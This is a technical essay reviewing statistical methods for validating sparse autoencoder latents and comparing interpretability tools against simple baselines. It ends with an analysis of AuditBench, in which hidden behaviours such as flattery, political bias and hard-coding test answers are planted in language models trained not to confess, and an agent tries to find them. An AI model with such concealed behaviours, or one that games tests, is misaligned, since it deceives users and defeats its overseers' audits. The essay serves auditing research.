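Latents can also pass a test for reasons other than luck. Suppose bad reviews activate a latent for boredom, and a latent for a film's length tends to be active in the same reviews. Testing the film-length latent alone will find a real association with bad reviews, and more data will make it more significant. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, therefore call a variable null if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. By that definition, the film-length latent may well be null. Testing one variable at a time can also miss variables that matter. If an outcome occurs when exactly one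 of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, although together they determine it.

Their method, Model-X knockoffs, has four steps:

1. Make a synthetic copy of every variable without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of variables with their copies must leave the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. The copy of the film-length latent is then as correlated with the boredom latent as the original is.
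2. Fit one model to the originals and copies together, such as a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero.
3. Score each pair by W, the size of the original's coefficient minus the size of the copy's.
4. Keep every variable with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the target false discovery rate.

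A null variable and its copy are interchangeable, so the variable's score W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The method needs no p-values, and the outcome can depend on the variables in any way. On data about Crohn's disease, it yielded twice as many genetic discoveries as the original analysis.

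Because of the 1 in the formula, the method keeps either no variables or at least ten when q is 10 per cent, so an auditor could not use it to confirm a list of only three latents for deception.

The guarantee also requires knowing the joint distribution of the variables. Candès and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable when unlabelled data are plentiful. Interpretability researchers have plenty, since they can run a model on as much unlabelled text as they like.

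### 129 latents for sentiment

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. That is too few sentences to estimate the correlations among all 32,768 latents, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 with the highest average activation. Selecting them didn't involve the labels, so it doesn't bias the test. With a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the method kept the 129 latents that scored at least 0.158. At most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3 per cent and (1 + 12)/129 is just over 10 per cent.

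The copies come from a normal distribution fitted to the latents, as the abstract acknowledges, although Enkhbayar also writes that the approach makes no assumption of normality. Latents are far from normal. The ten highest-scoring ones are active on between 5 and 74 per cent of inputs and are exactly zero on the rest. A normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero and can be negative, so counting zeros would distinguish a latent from its copy. Swapping the two would therefore change the joint distribution, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold.

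It is unclear how much this matters. The copies roughly match the latents' averages and correlations, which may be most of what a logistic regression uses. Candès and colleagues also found in preliminary simulations that the method tolerates some error in the distribution. A researcher could check by inventing labels that depend on a few known latents, running the method on the real activations and counting the false selections. Enkhbayar reports no such check. The fit would probably be worse in the rest of the dictionary. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one small SAE in which three quarters of the latents were each active on fewer than 1.25 per cent of tokens.

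Several of Enkhbayar's conclusions would be too strong even if the copies were perfect:

- He concludes that 75 per cent of the tested latents are noise or spurious correlations. Failing to pass isn't evidence of that, and a latent that duplicates another can be null while being strongly associated with sentiment.
- He suggests reporting that "at most 10%" of the 129 are false. The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions, so the share in any one run can be higher.
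- The selected latents' average score is 5.4 times the average size of the others' scores, which he treats as evidence of real signal because it is well above 2 to 3. But selecting the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise already gives a ratio of about 2.
- A classifier reached 77.4 per cent accuracy, but on the sentences used to fit it. With 512 latents and 512 copies as inputs, it would probably beat 50 per cent even on random labels.

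The knockoff copies are random, and the paper uses a single seed, so another draw might select a different set of latents. A latent may also pass because it is a proxy for one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out. The study usefully shows that knockoffs can run on SAE latents, but nobody has verified that the error rate meets the 10 per cent target.

### Testing hypotheses that a model invents

An auditor may not have a fixed list of candidates. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies searches in which one language model proposes hypotheses about another model's behaviour. Each hypothesis describes a general pattern, such as an image generator drawing more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than an angry one. The number of hypotheses depends on how the search goes, and the same hypothesis may be tested in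 several rounds.

Madras and colleagues combine the rounds using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. They convert each p-value with the formula κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1 and chosen in advance. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. If a second batch of queries gives the same result, the two e-values multiply to 25. Multiplying the p-values instead would not give a valid p-value.

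The eBH procedure, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, then selects the discoveries. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate α, it finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least K/(kα), and counts those k as discoveries. If K is 30 and α is 10 per cent, a lone discovery needs an e-value of at least 300, while ten discoveries need at least 30 each. The false discovery rate stays at or below α however the hypotheses are related.

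The auditor normally has to fix K in advance, and overestimating it wastes power. If the search tests only 12 hypotheses, a lone discovery would need 120 instead of 300. But using the actual number can break the guarantee, because that number may depend on the results. The method that Madras and colleagues propose, DISCO, limits this dependence. It stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or after three batches, and the model choosing what to test next sees only the rough range of each e-value, never the target's answers. (They also ran a version that shows the exact values, under a different bound.)

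The experiments covered two text tasks and three image tasks. Each search used 400 to 900 queries, in batches of 20 to 50. To check a discovery, Madras and colleagues tested it again on 100 fresh queries. If a discovery is false, its new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so doubling the share of p-values above 0.5 estimates the share of false discoveries. They separately counted a discovery as true if its new p-value was at most 0.05.

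| Method | False discovery rate, text | True discoveries, text | False discovery rate, images | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target about itself | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Accepting any e-value above 10 | 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

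The investigator agent from AuditBench, a test of auditing methods, adapts its questions to earlier answers and reports apparent patterns. In one search, it reported that an image model often failed to complete half-hidden Chinese characters, but the model succeeded on 95 of 100 new queries.

The fourth method doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses, yet it had almost no false discoveries. Testing claims properly seems to have mattered more than the correction did in these tasks. That result may not carry over to SAE latents, because most latents have nothing to do with any given concept. In a simulation where real effects were rare, the same method exceeded the target rate, while DISCO stayed below it.

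The check on fresh queries is also weakened because the same model proposed each hypothesis and wrote the new queries for it. A pattern could depend on that model's style of prompt and still pass. eBH missed its target on one image task, where self-report still had a false discovery rate of 0.29. Madras and colleagues suspect some hypotheses were too vague to test.

### Searching on one half and confirming on the other

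The simplest safeguard is to split the texts randomly in half, a method Bennett and colleagues accept for brain scans that needs neither synthetic copies nor e-values. The researcher searches one half in any way and tests only the resulting short list of latents on the other, so the correction has to cover only that list. For 20 latents, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, compared with 0.0000007 for the whole dictionary. Each listed latent's score on the second half is also unbiased, provided the researcher reports all 20 and doesn't pick the best again.

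Splitting the data reduces power because each half has fewer texts. Suppose a real latent has an 80 per cent chance of passing a Bonferroni-corrected test of all 73,728 latents on the full data. With the data split, it has about a 68 per cent chance of making the top 20 on the first half and an 86 per cent chance of passing on the second, or 59 per cent overall. About 28 per cent more texts would raise the overall chance back to 80 per cent. That is a small addition when texts are easy to generate, but a serious burden if an expert has to label each example of deception.

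Madras and colleagues measured a similar loss. When they used half the queries to search and half to test the results with eBH, the number of true discoveries fell by 36 per cent on average. Part of that loss comes from the strictness of eBH, so splitting alone would reduce discoveries by less.

A split works only if the halves are independent. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so each document has to go entirely into one half. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding latents in image models, similarly keeps all patches of an image on the same side of the split. It then uses the held-out patches to choose how many latents to keep, so an unbiased estimate of accuracy would need a third set. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses three sets, with 60 per cent of the data for training the SAE, 20 per cent for assigning concepts to latents and 20 per cent for testing what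 the latents do.

### Associated with a concept but not used

A latent can pass every test so far and still be mislabeled. Researchers often find "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on reasoning text and other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found such latents in 22 configurations and activated many of them by inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text. These latents apparently respond to words common in reasoning text. Retesting them on the other half of the same texts wouldn't reveal this, because the same words would be common there too.

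A latent may also carry information about the concept without the model using it. In Enkhbayar's study the outcome was a human label for each sentence, so the analysis never involved the model's output, and he notes that the method doesn't establish causal importance. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that using the model's output isn't enough either. If two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second, the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing. Running the model on more ordinary text can't distinguish the two. Knockoffs can't either, because neither activation adds information about the output once the other is known, so both count as null.

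Guo and colleagues found the same gap in real models. They ranked latents with a method that allows for correlations and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the results. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but across four models, a probe correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. These figures are low partly because the probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that were never active there, which counted as wrong.

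*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a more encouraging result. It selected the latents most strongly associated with particular next tokens and tested whether removing each one harmed prediction of its associated token more than other predictions. This happened for 45 per cent of 405 latents, compared with 0.5 per cent of similarly active control latents. Association is therefore a useful guide to which latents matter, but more than half of the selected latents had no detectable specific effect. Some of those may still matter, because the positive controls failed in the larger model, leaving it unclear how often the test misses real effects there. Activating latents where they were normally silent produced the expected effect for 65 per cent.

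*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) names latents by the tests they have passed. A latent that ranks highly on one set of data is a "candidate", one that also passes on a second set and beats matched controls is "validated", and only one that also passes intervention tests is "causal". A validated latent may be enough for an auditor who wants to detect deception, but preventing deception by suppressing a latent requires a causal one. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that latents whose activations match a concept are often poor at steering a model towards it.

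Researchers can also search for causal latents directly. Guo and colleagues did this with gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a small change in each latent. Computing them takes one backward pass per prompt. The gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of removals. Choosing the latents with the largest estimated effects is still a search through thousands of candidates, so they chose latents using one set of prompts and measured the effects of removing them using another. In every task and model they compared, removing these latents had larger effects than removing latents chosen by correlation.

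## Sparse autoencoders against simple supervised methods

A latent can pass every test described so far and still not be worth using. Suppose a latent detects deception with an AUROC of 0.85, no random network or random dictionary gets above 0.60, the score stays about the same on new texts, and suppressing the latent makes the model less deceptive. If logistic regression on the same activations scores 0.98, an auditor who wants to detect deception should use logistic regression.

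Unlike a null baseline, a simple competent baseline is what the auditor would otherwise use, so the gap between its score and the interpretability method's measures what the auditor gains or loses by switching to the method.

### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison for probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, which SAEBench later adopted, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. All probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The five baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision-tree ensembles and small neural networks, all applied directly to the activations. For each SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose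 average activation differed most between the two classes. They did this for SAEs of three dictionary sizes, which gave six SAE probes.

They hoped that SAE probes would do well when training data are poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn noise. So besides standard conditions they tried four difficult ones:

- **scarce data**, with 2 to 1,024 training examples;
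- **class imbalance**, with 5 to 95 per cent of examples positive;
- **label noise**, with up to half of the training labels corrupted;
- **covariate shift**, where the test texts differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language (eight datasets).

For the first two, and for standard conditions, they used a design they call the "quiver of arrows". It imitates a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score. The value of SAE probes is then

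gain = test AUROC of the method chosen from baselines and SAE probes − test AUROC of the method chosen from baselines alone

The gain from adding an SAE probe to a toolkit of baselines measures its usefulness better than the share of datasets on which it beats a baseline. Suppose an SAE probe loses to logistic regression on 95 datasets out of 100 but wins by 20 points on the other five. Its win rate is only 5 per cent, but if validation scores can be used to pick out those five, adding it to the toolkit raises the average by one point. Now suppose it narrowly beats logistic regression on 60 datasets, but nearest neighbours beats both on all 60. Adding the SAE probe then gains nothing, despite its 60 per cent win rate against logistic regression.

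Choosing the method on validation data and scoring it on test data also avoids the bias from reporting the best of several SAE probes.

The gain can be negative because a method may look best on validation data by luck. With about 200 validation examples and a true AUROC of 0.9, the standard error of a validation score is about 2 points. Lucky validation scores seem to explain why the toolkit with SAE probes did slightly worse than the one without them in standard conditions. The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. If all 11 methods had been equally good, it would have chosen an SAE probe for about 62.

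Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any setting with scarce or imbalanced data. The evidence is weakest for the smallest training sets, where several methods often had perfect validation scores. Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, which made the test close to a head-to-head comparison. They chose a head-to-head comparison for label noise and covariate shift because corrupted or unrepresentative validation data can't be used to identify the best method. Logistic regression did better on average in both cases.

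In one failure under covariate shift, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it does not respond to the French phrase.

The unit of analysis is the dataset, and the plots of average gain include 95 per cent intervals. The intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about new kinds of task, because the datasets come in families; 21 of them, for example, concern two-word phrases such as "living room" or "blood pressure". SAE probes on their own averaged below logistic regression in every condition, which is evidence that they are worse. The toolkit results only fail to show a benefit. Concluding that SAE probes add nothing useful would require the upper end of each interval to lie below the smallest gain that would matter, and the paper does not specify that threshold.

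Win rates also depend heavily on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, and the SAE win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they added a baseline probe that also reads the whole text, with learned weights for each token. Those percentages fit one, nine and four wins in 46 datasets, and the fall from nine to four is not quite significant (p is at least 0.06). It still shows that much of an apparent advantage can come from giving one method more of the text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the team's results as "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months earlier.

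### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both detectors, which only read activations, and steering, which changes activations so that the model's output includes a chosen concept. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are existing descriptions of SAE latents, so each has a latent that supposedly represents it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the supervised methods.

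For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Each concept had ten instructions, five for choosing how strongly to steer and five for the final score.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
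|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |

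The detection results reflect the quality of the descriptions as much as that of the SAEs. Choosing a latent with labelled examples instead of by its description raises the AUROC by 22 points, to within 2.5 points of the best method. But a classifier that only counts words does almost as well as that latent, so the task apparently requires little more than recognizing vocabulary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are often shallow and that they account for at least part of the poor SAE results.

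For steering, prompting scores more than five times as high as the SAE, so the two would not count as equivalent under any reasonable margin. But the linear probe steers worse than the SAE, even though it is one of the best detectors, so the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is not true of every simple baseline.

Wu and colleagues ran paired t-tests on the detection scores, with the concept as the unit of analysis. The top three methods did not differ significantly from one another, and five supervised methods significantly beat the SAE. The main tables give no intervals, so readers can't test whether the top three are equivalent.

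They also report how often each method steers better than the SAE on the same concept. Difference in means wins 58.7 per cent of the time according to their table, although the text gives 61.6. Its average score is 45 per cent higher than the SAE's, so it must win by a wider margin than it loses. In the later of the two layers in Gemma-2-9B, its win rate is only 52.2 per cent. The standard error for 500 concepts can be as large as 2.2 points, so this small lead over 50 per cent may be due to chance.

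### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. They wanted a task that people care about for its own sake and on which SAEs might do better than other methods, so they chose detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, even if the prompt contains a jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its safety training).

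They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only for synonyms of the key words. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts.

Probes limited to a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on further prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new sources and jailbreaks. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking that a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

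One experiment compared a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations with a probe on the original activations. The two should perform equally well if the only problem is the restriction to a few latents. On familiar kinds of prompt, the reconstruction probe's AUROC was just 0.002 lower. On the new kinds, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a retrained one. So the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly for generalising.

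This is good evidence that these SAEs are inferior for this task, but much weaker evidence about other tasks. The thousands of prompts cover only one concept, and the test set contains only two new jailbreaks, so the prompts are not independent tests of generalisation. The published tables give no uncertainty intervals. The linear probe also scored 0.999, which left almost no room for an SAE to do better.

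A reader of the post objected that the labels are based on a human concept of harmful intent. The SAE may have found a slightly different concept that the model uses, in which case a probe trained directly on the human labels would naturally outperform it. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a fairer test of whether SAEs find what the model uses, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a filter for harmful requests.

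Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere, though they did not conclude that SAEs are useless. No single failure changed their view much, but they thought a major advance in interpretability should have clearly beaten baselines more often by then.

### Choosing latents that steer better

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* responds to the steering results by arguing that Wu and colleagues used the wrong latents. To give each latent an output score, the researchers find the words that its direction should promote, activate it strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely those words become. They discard low-scoring latents and steer with the rest, using the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B.

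| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement. But at layer 31, three quarters of the increase over the original result appeared in the rerun before any filtering. The researchers suggest that this is because the rerun used different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable. Within the rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They did not rerun the baselines, whose scores might also have risen.

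The filtered average also seems to cover only the concepts whose latents passed, while the baselines' averages cover all concepts. That resembles reporting a drug's effect only in the patients who responded to it. A fair comparison would score every method on the same concepts or count a discarded concept as a failure. The toolkit design would also work, using the SAE when its latent passes and another method when it doesn't, and checking whether the overall average rises. Without such a comparison, the study shows that filtering helps SAEs, which still score far below prompting, but not that they are superior or equivalent to ReFT-r1 or LoRA.

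Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the automatic descriptions by matching latents to the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each latent. They tuned the method on one layer of Gemma-2-9B and seven of the forums, which left the second layer and the other four forums as a held-out test. In several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*.

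A steered response can score well even when it is odd. With a latent for alcohol switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The response scored 1.5 out of 2.

The unit of analysis is again a concept paired with its latent, and Jørgensen and Hansen report bootstrap intervals. But their LoRA figure comes from a different set of concepts. Their own concepts are simple tags selected because a latent matched them well, and prompting also scored higher on these than on the original concepts. The results therefore don't establish that SAE steering is equivalent to LoRA, though they show that it is still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts, but that training is a reason to use a prompt if the goal is just to make a model mention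 baseball. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining a latent with similar ones. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly each latent has to be activated before it steers. In one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 46 per cent of latents needed more than the highest strength tested, compared with 2.7 per cent in an earlier layer. An average over only the latents that respond would hide this difference.

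*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains one layer's latents to predict the next layer's. It compares steering methods at strengths that change the model's output by the same amount, so a method can't win just by steering more strongly.

One recent result favours SAEs over a competent baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses SAE latents to correct how a driving model scores possible routes. This reduced the error in the predicted path by 3.44 per cent, compared with 2.86 per cent for an encoder of the same size trained from random weights directly on the correction task. That control is much harder to beat than a frozen random encoder. But the advantage is 0.58 percentage points, and whether the SAE is really better depends on how much the results vary between training runs.

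### Discovering concepts nobody specified

The broadest defence of SAEs is that all these tests use them for the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs may be weak at acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. Researchers supply the concept in detection and steering, but in discovery they are looking for it, as when they ask what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. "Unknown" means only that the researcher couldn't have named the right concept in advance. For example, surprise is a familiar idea, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

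This distinction explains why logistic regression wins so easily in tests that supply labels, which it needs and an SAE doesn't. Peng and colleagues also point out that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so a direct probe has a natural advantage. (That alone doesn't settle which will generalise better.)

However, discovery also has competent baselines. Smith and colleagues noticed through an SAE latent that only their harmless prompts contained questions, a clue that would have let probes classify prompts without detecting harm. They removed such clues before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe. They doubt they would have noticed this pattern using linear probes alone.

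Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience, then checked whether they had needed the SAE. One of its latents appeared to separate human from AI-written text by punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation, which gave the same clue. In a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammar, both a latent and logistic regression exposed wrong labels, but the latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often on the mislabelled sentences.

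Each of these case studies covers one dataset, and none estimates how often either method would find a problem. They show that SAEs can make discoveries and that simpler methods can sometimes make the same ones, but not that the methods are equivalent. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a single classifier yields one direction that mixes several clues, which an SAE can separate, and that existing tools make SAE latents easy to look up.

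A person may also know what the unwanted concept is but have no labels that isolate it. In the comments on the DeepMind post, a researcher who worked on SHIFT, a method that removes a bias by switching off latents, argued that most of interpretability's value lies in such cases. In the earlier example of male professors and female nurses, profession labels can't separate job from gender, but a person reading descriptions of latents can pick out the ones about gender. The same researcher conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes the task weaker evidence for SAEs. The argument would be stronger for a concept with no obvious words to delete.

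To test the discovery defence, researchers could plant problems in many datasets or models and give two groups the same time to find them. One group would have SAEs, and the other would have only simpler tools such as clustering, keyword search and a language model that reads the texts. Researchers would score each group on the share of planted problems it finds and on its false alarms. Each planted problem would count as one observation, however many latents or texts the groups examined.

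## AuditBench: whether feature tools help an auditor find hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that experiment, with an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama-3.3-70B, such as always flattering the user, giving Anthropic's researchers only praise, and quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Each behaviour appears in four copies, for 56 models in total. The four copies differ in whether the behaviour was taught through documents describing it or through example conversations, and in how strongly the model was trained not to confess.

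The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also gets one extra tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits up to ten guesses. It succeeds if a second language model judges that any guess captures the planted behaviour. The agent audits each of the 56 models 16 times in each of the 13 configurations, so each configuration's success rate comes from 896 runs.

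### What the tools added

Black-box tools only send text to the model and read its replies, while white-box tools read or change its activations.

| The agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and choosing how replies begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
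| Chat and any of those three tools without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

With the best tool, a helper model writes up to 100 document openings, the audited model continues each one, and the agent reads the results. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never used it. So the helper accounts for the gain. The comparison with white-box tools is not quite equal, because those tools had no helper that could follow up the agent's ideas. The 25,000-token limit also doesn't count the tools' output.

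The five white-box tools were an SAE, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates activations into likely next words) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations). On models trained less strongly against confessing, the tools averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone, if the models were taught through documents, and 34.4 per cent, compared with 33.5, if they were taught through conversations. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools scored lower than chat alone, by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations.

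These differences average out to a gain of 0.1 points over the four classes. But that average includes honesty steering, which lost 13.2 points, so the other four tools must have gained about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave "little benefit on any target model type".

The SAE tool gives the agent a fixed list of latents. It runs the model on 50 prompts, takes the 50 most active latents at each token, and filters out those that concern only syntax or don't fit a common theme. The paper's example of a success is a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, after seeing latents for AI governance and regulation. Taken alone, that difference has a p-value of about 0.015. But the SAE could have stood out on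 any of 56 models, and a Bonferroni correction for 56 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0009.

This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to choose settings for their tools, including the SAE's filter. All 12 come from the two classes trained less strongly against confessing, which are the only classes where white-box tools helped on average. Some of the gain may therefore come from tuning on the test models. Reporting results separately for the eight behaviours not used in the tuning would show how much.

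### 896 runs or 14 behaviours

If the 896 runs were independent, the standard error of the chat-only success rate would be √(0.355 × 0.645 / 896), or 1.6 points, and the 95 per cent interval would run from about 32 to 39 per cent. But the runs come in groups of 64 that share a behaviour, and some behaviours are much easier to find than others. The correction for this is

clustered standard error = standard error × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

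where m is the number of runs per behaviour and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same behaviour. If ρ is 0.5, the multiplier is √(1 + 63 × 0.5), or 5.7, and the standard error is 9.1 points. The 896 runs then carry about as much information as 28 independent ones. With 14 behaviours, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 16 to 55 per cent.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, and the true value may be higher. With chat alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and Sheshadri and colleagues say it also reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. If it found all four about equally often, it must have found the other ten behaviours in only 12 per cent of runs on average. The correlation would then be about 0.6 even if those ten were equally hard to find.

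The smaller standard error is roughly right for estimating how this agent would do if it audited the same 56 models again. But an auditor wants to know how the agent would do on a behaviour nobody has planted yet, and for that question the unit of analysis is the behaviour. More runs on the same 14 behaviours would hardly help, because even with unlimited runs the standard error would be 9.0 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 130 behaviours.

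Even 130 behaviours would support a general claim only if they resembled the ones auditors will face. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their test behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training on one behaviour leaves traces in a model's activations that a flaw acquired more gradually might not leave.

### Pairing by behaviour

Comparisons between tools are more precise than these intervals suggest, because every tool faced the same behaviours. As with paired seeds, subtracting one tool's success rate from another's for each behaviour cancels what they share, which here is how easy the behaviour is to find. For the best black-box tool against chat alone, the difference is 22.5 points:

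| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| All runs independent | 2.3 | 18 to 27 |
| Clustered, each tool tested on different behaviours | 13.1 | −4 to 49 |
| Clustered and paired, correlation 0.7 between tools | 7.2 | 7 to 38 |
| Clustered and paired, correlation 0.9 between tools | 4.1 | 14 to 31 |

The correlation is between the two tools' success rates across behaviours. The paper reports results for every tool on every model, so readers can calculate the 14 paired differences instead of assuming a correlation. The best black-box tool helps under either assumption in the table.

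The evidence on white-box tools is weaker. Their average gain of 6.7 points on the easiest class of models is significant only if the gains on individual behaviours have a standard deviation below about 12 points. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, contributes at least 1.5 of the 6.7 points, because activation oracles raised the number of successful runs on it from 1 to 14 out of 16, and the SAE raised it to 8.

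"Little benefit" also does not show that the SAE makes no difference. Suppose the agent did equally well with and without the SAE, and differences of up to 5 points count as negligible. The 90 per cent interval would fit within that margin only if the success rates with and without the SAE had a correlation above 0.95. The correlation could easily be lower for a tool that changes what the agent looks for. For example, Petri's transcripts raised the number of successes on excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64 and cut those on animal welfare from 60 to 37.

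The benchmark's assay sensitivity, meaning its ability to show that a good tool helps, also varies. The black-box tools show that a good tool can raise the overall success rate. But on the models taught through conversations and trained more strongly against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse, so a failure by the SAE on those models is uninformative. A positive control would be to add a few latents that plainly describe the planted behaviour to the usual list given to the agent. If it still failed, the problem would lie with the agent.

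There is some evidence that an agent can miss a behaviour even when its tool turns up a relevant clue. One model cheats at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE's list for this model included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

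### Guessing, shuffled features and clean models

Chat alone is a simple competent baseline. AuditBench has no null baselines for the agent, and three would be cheap to add.

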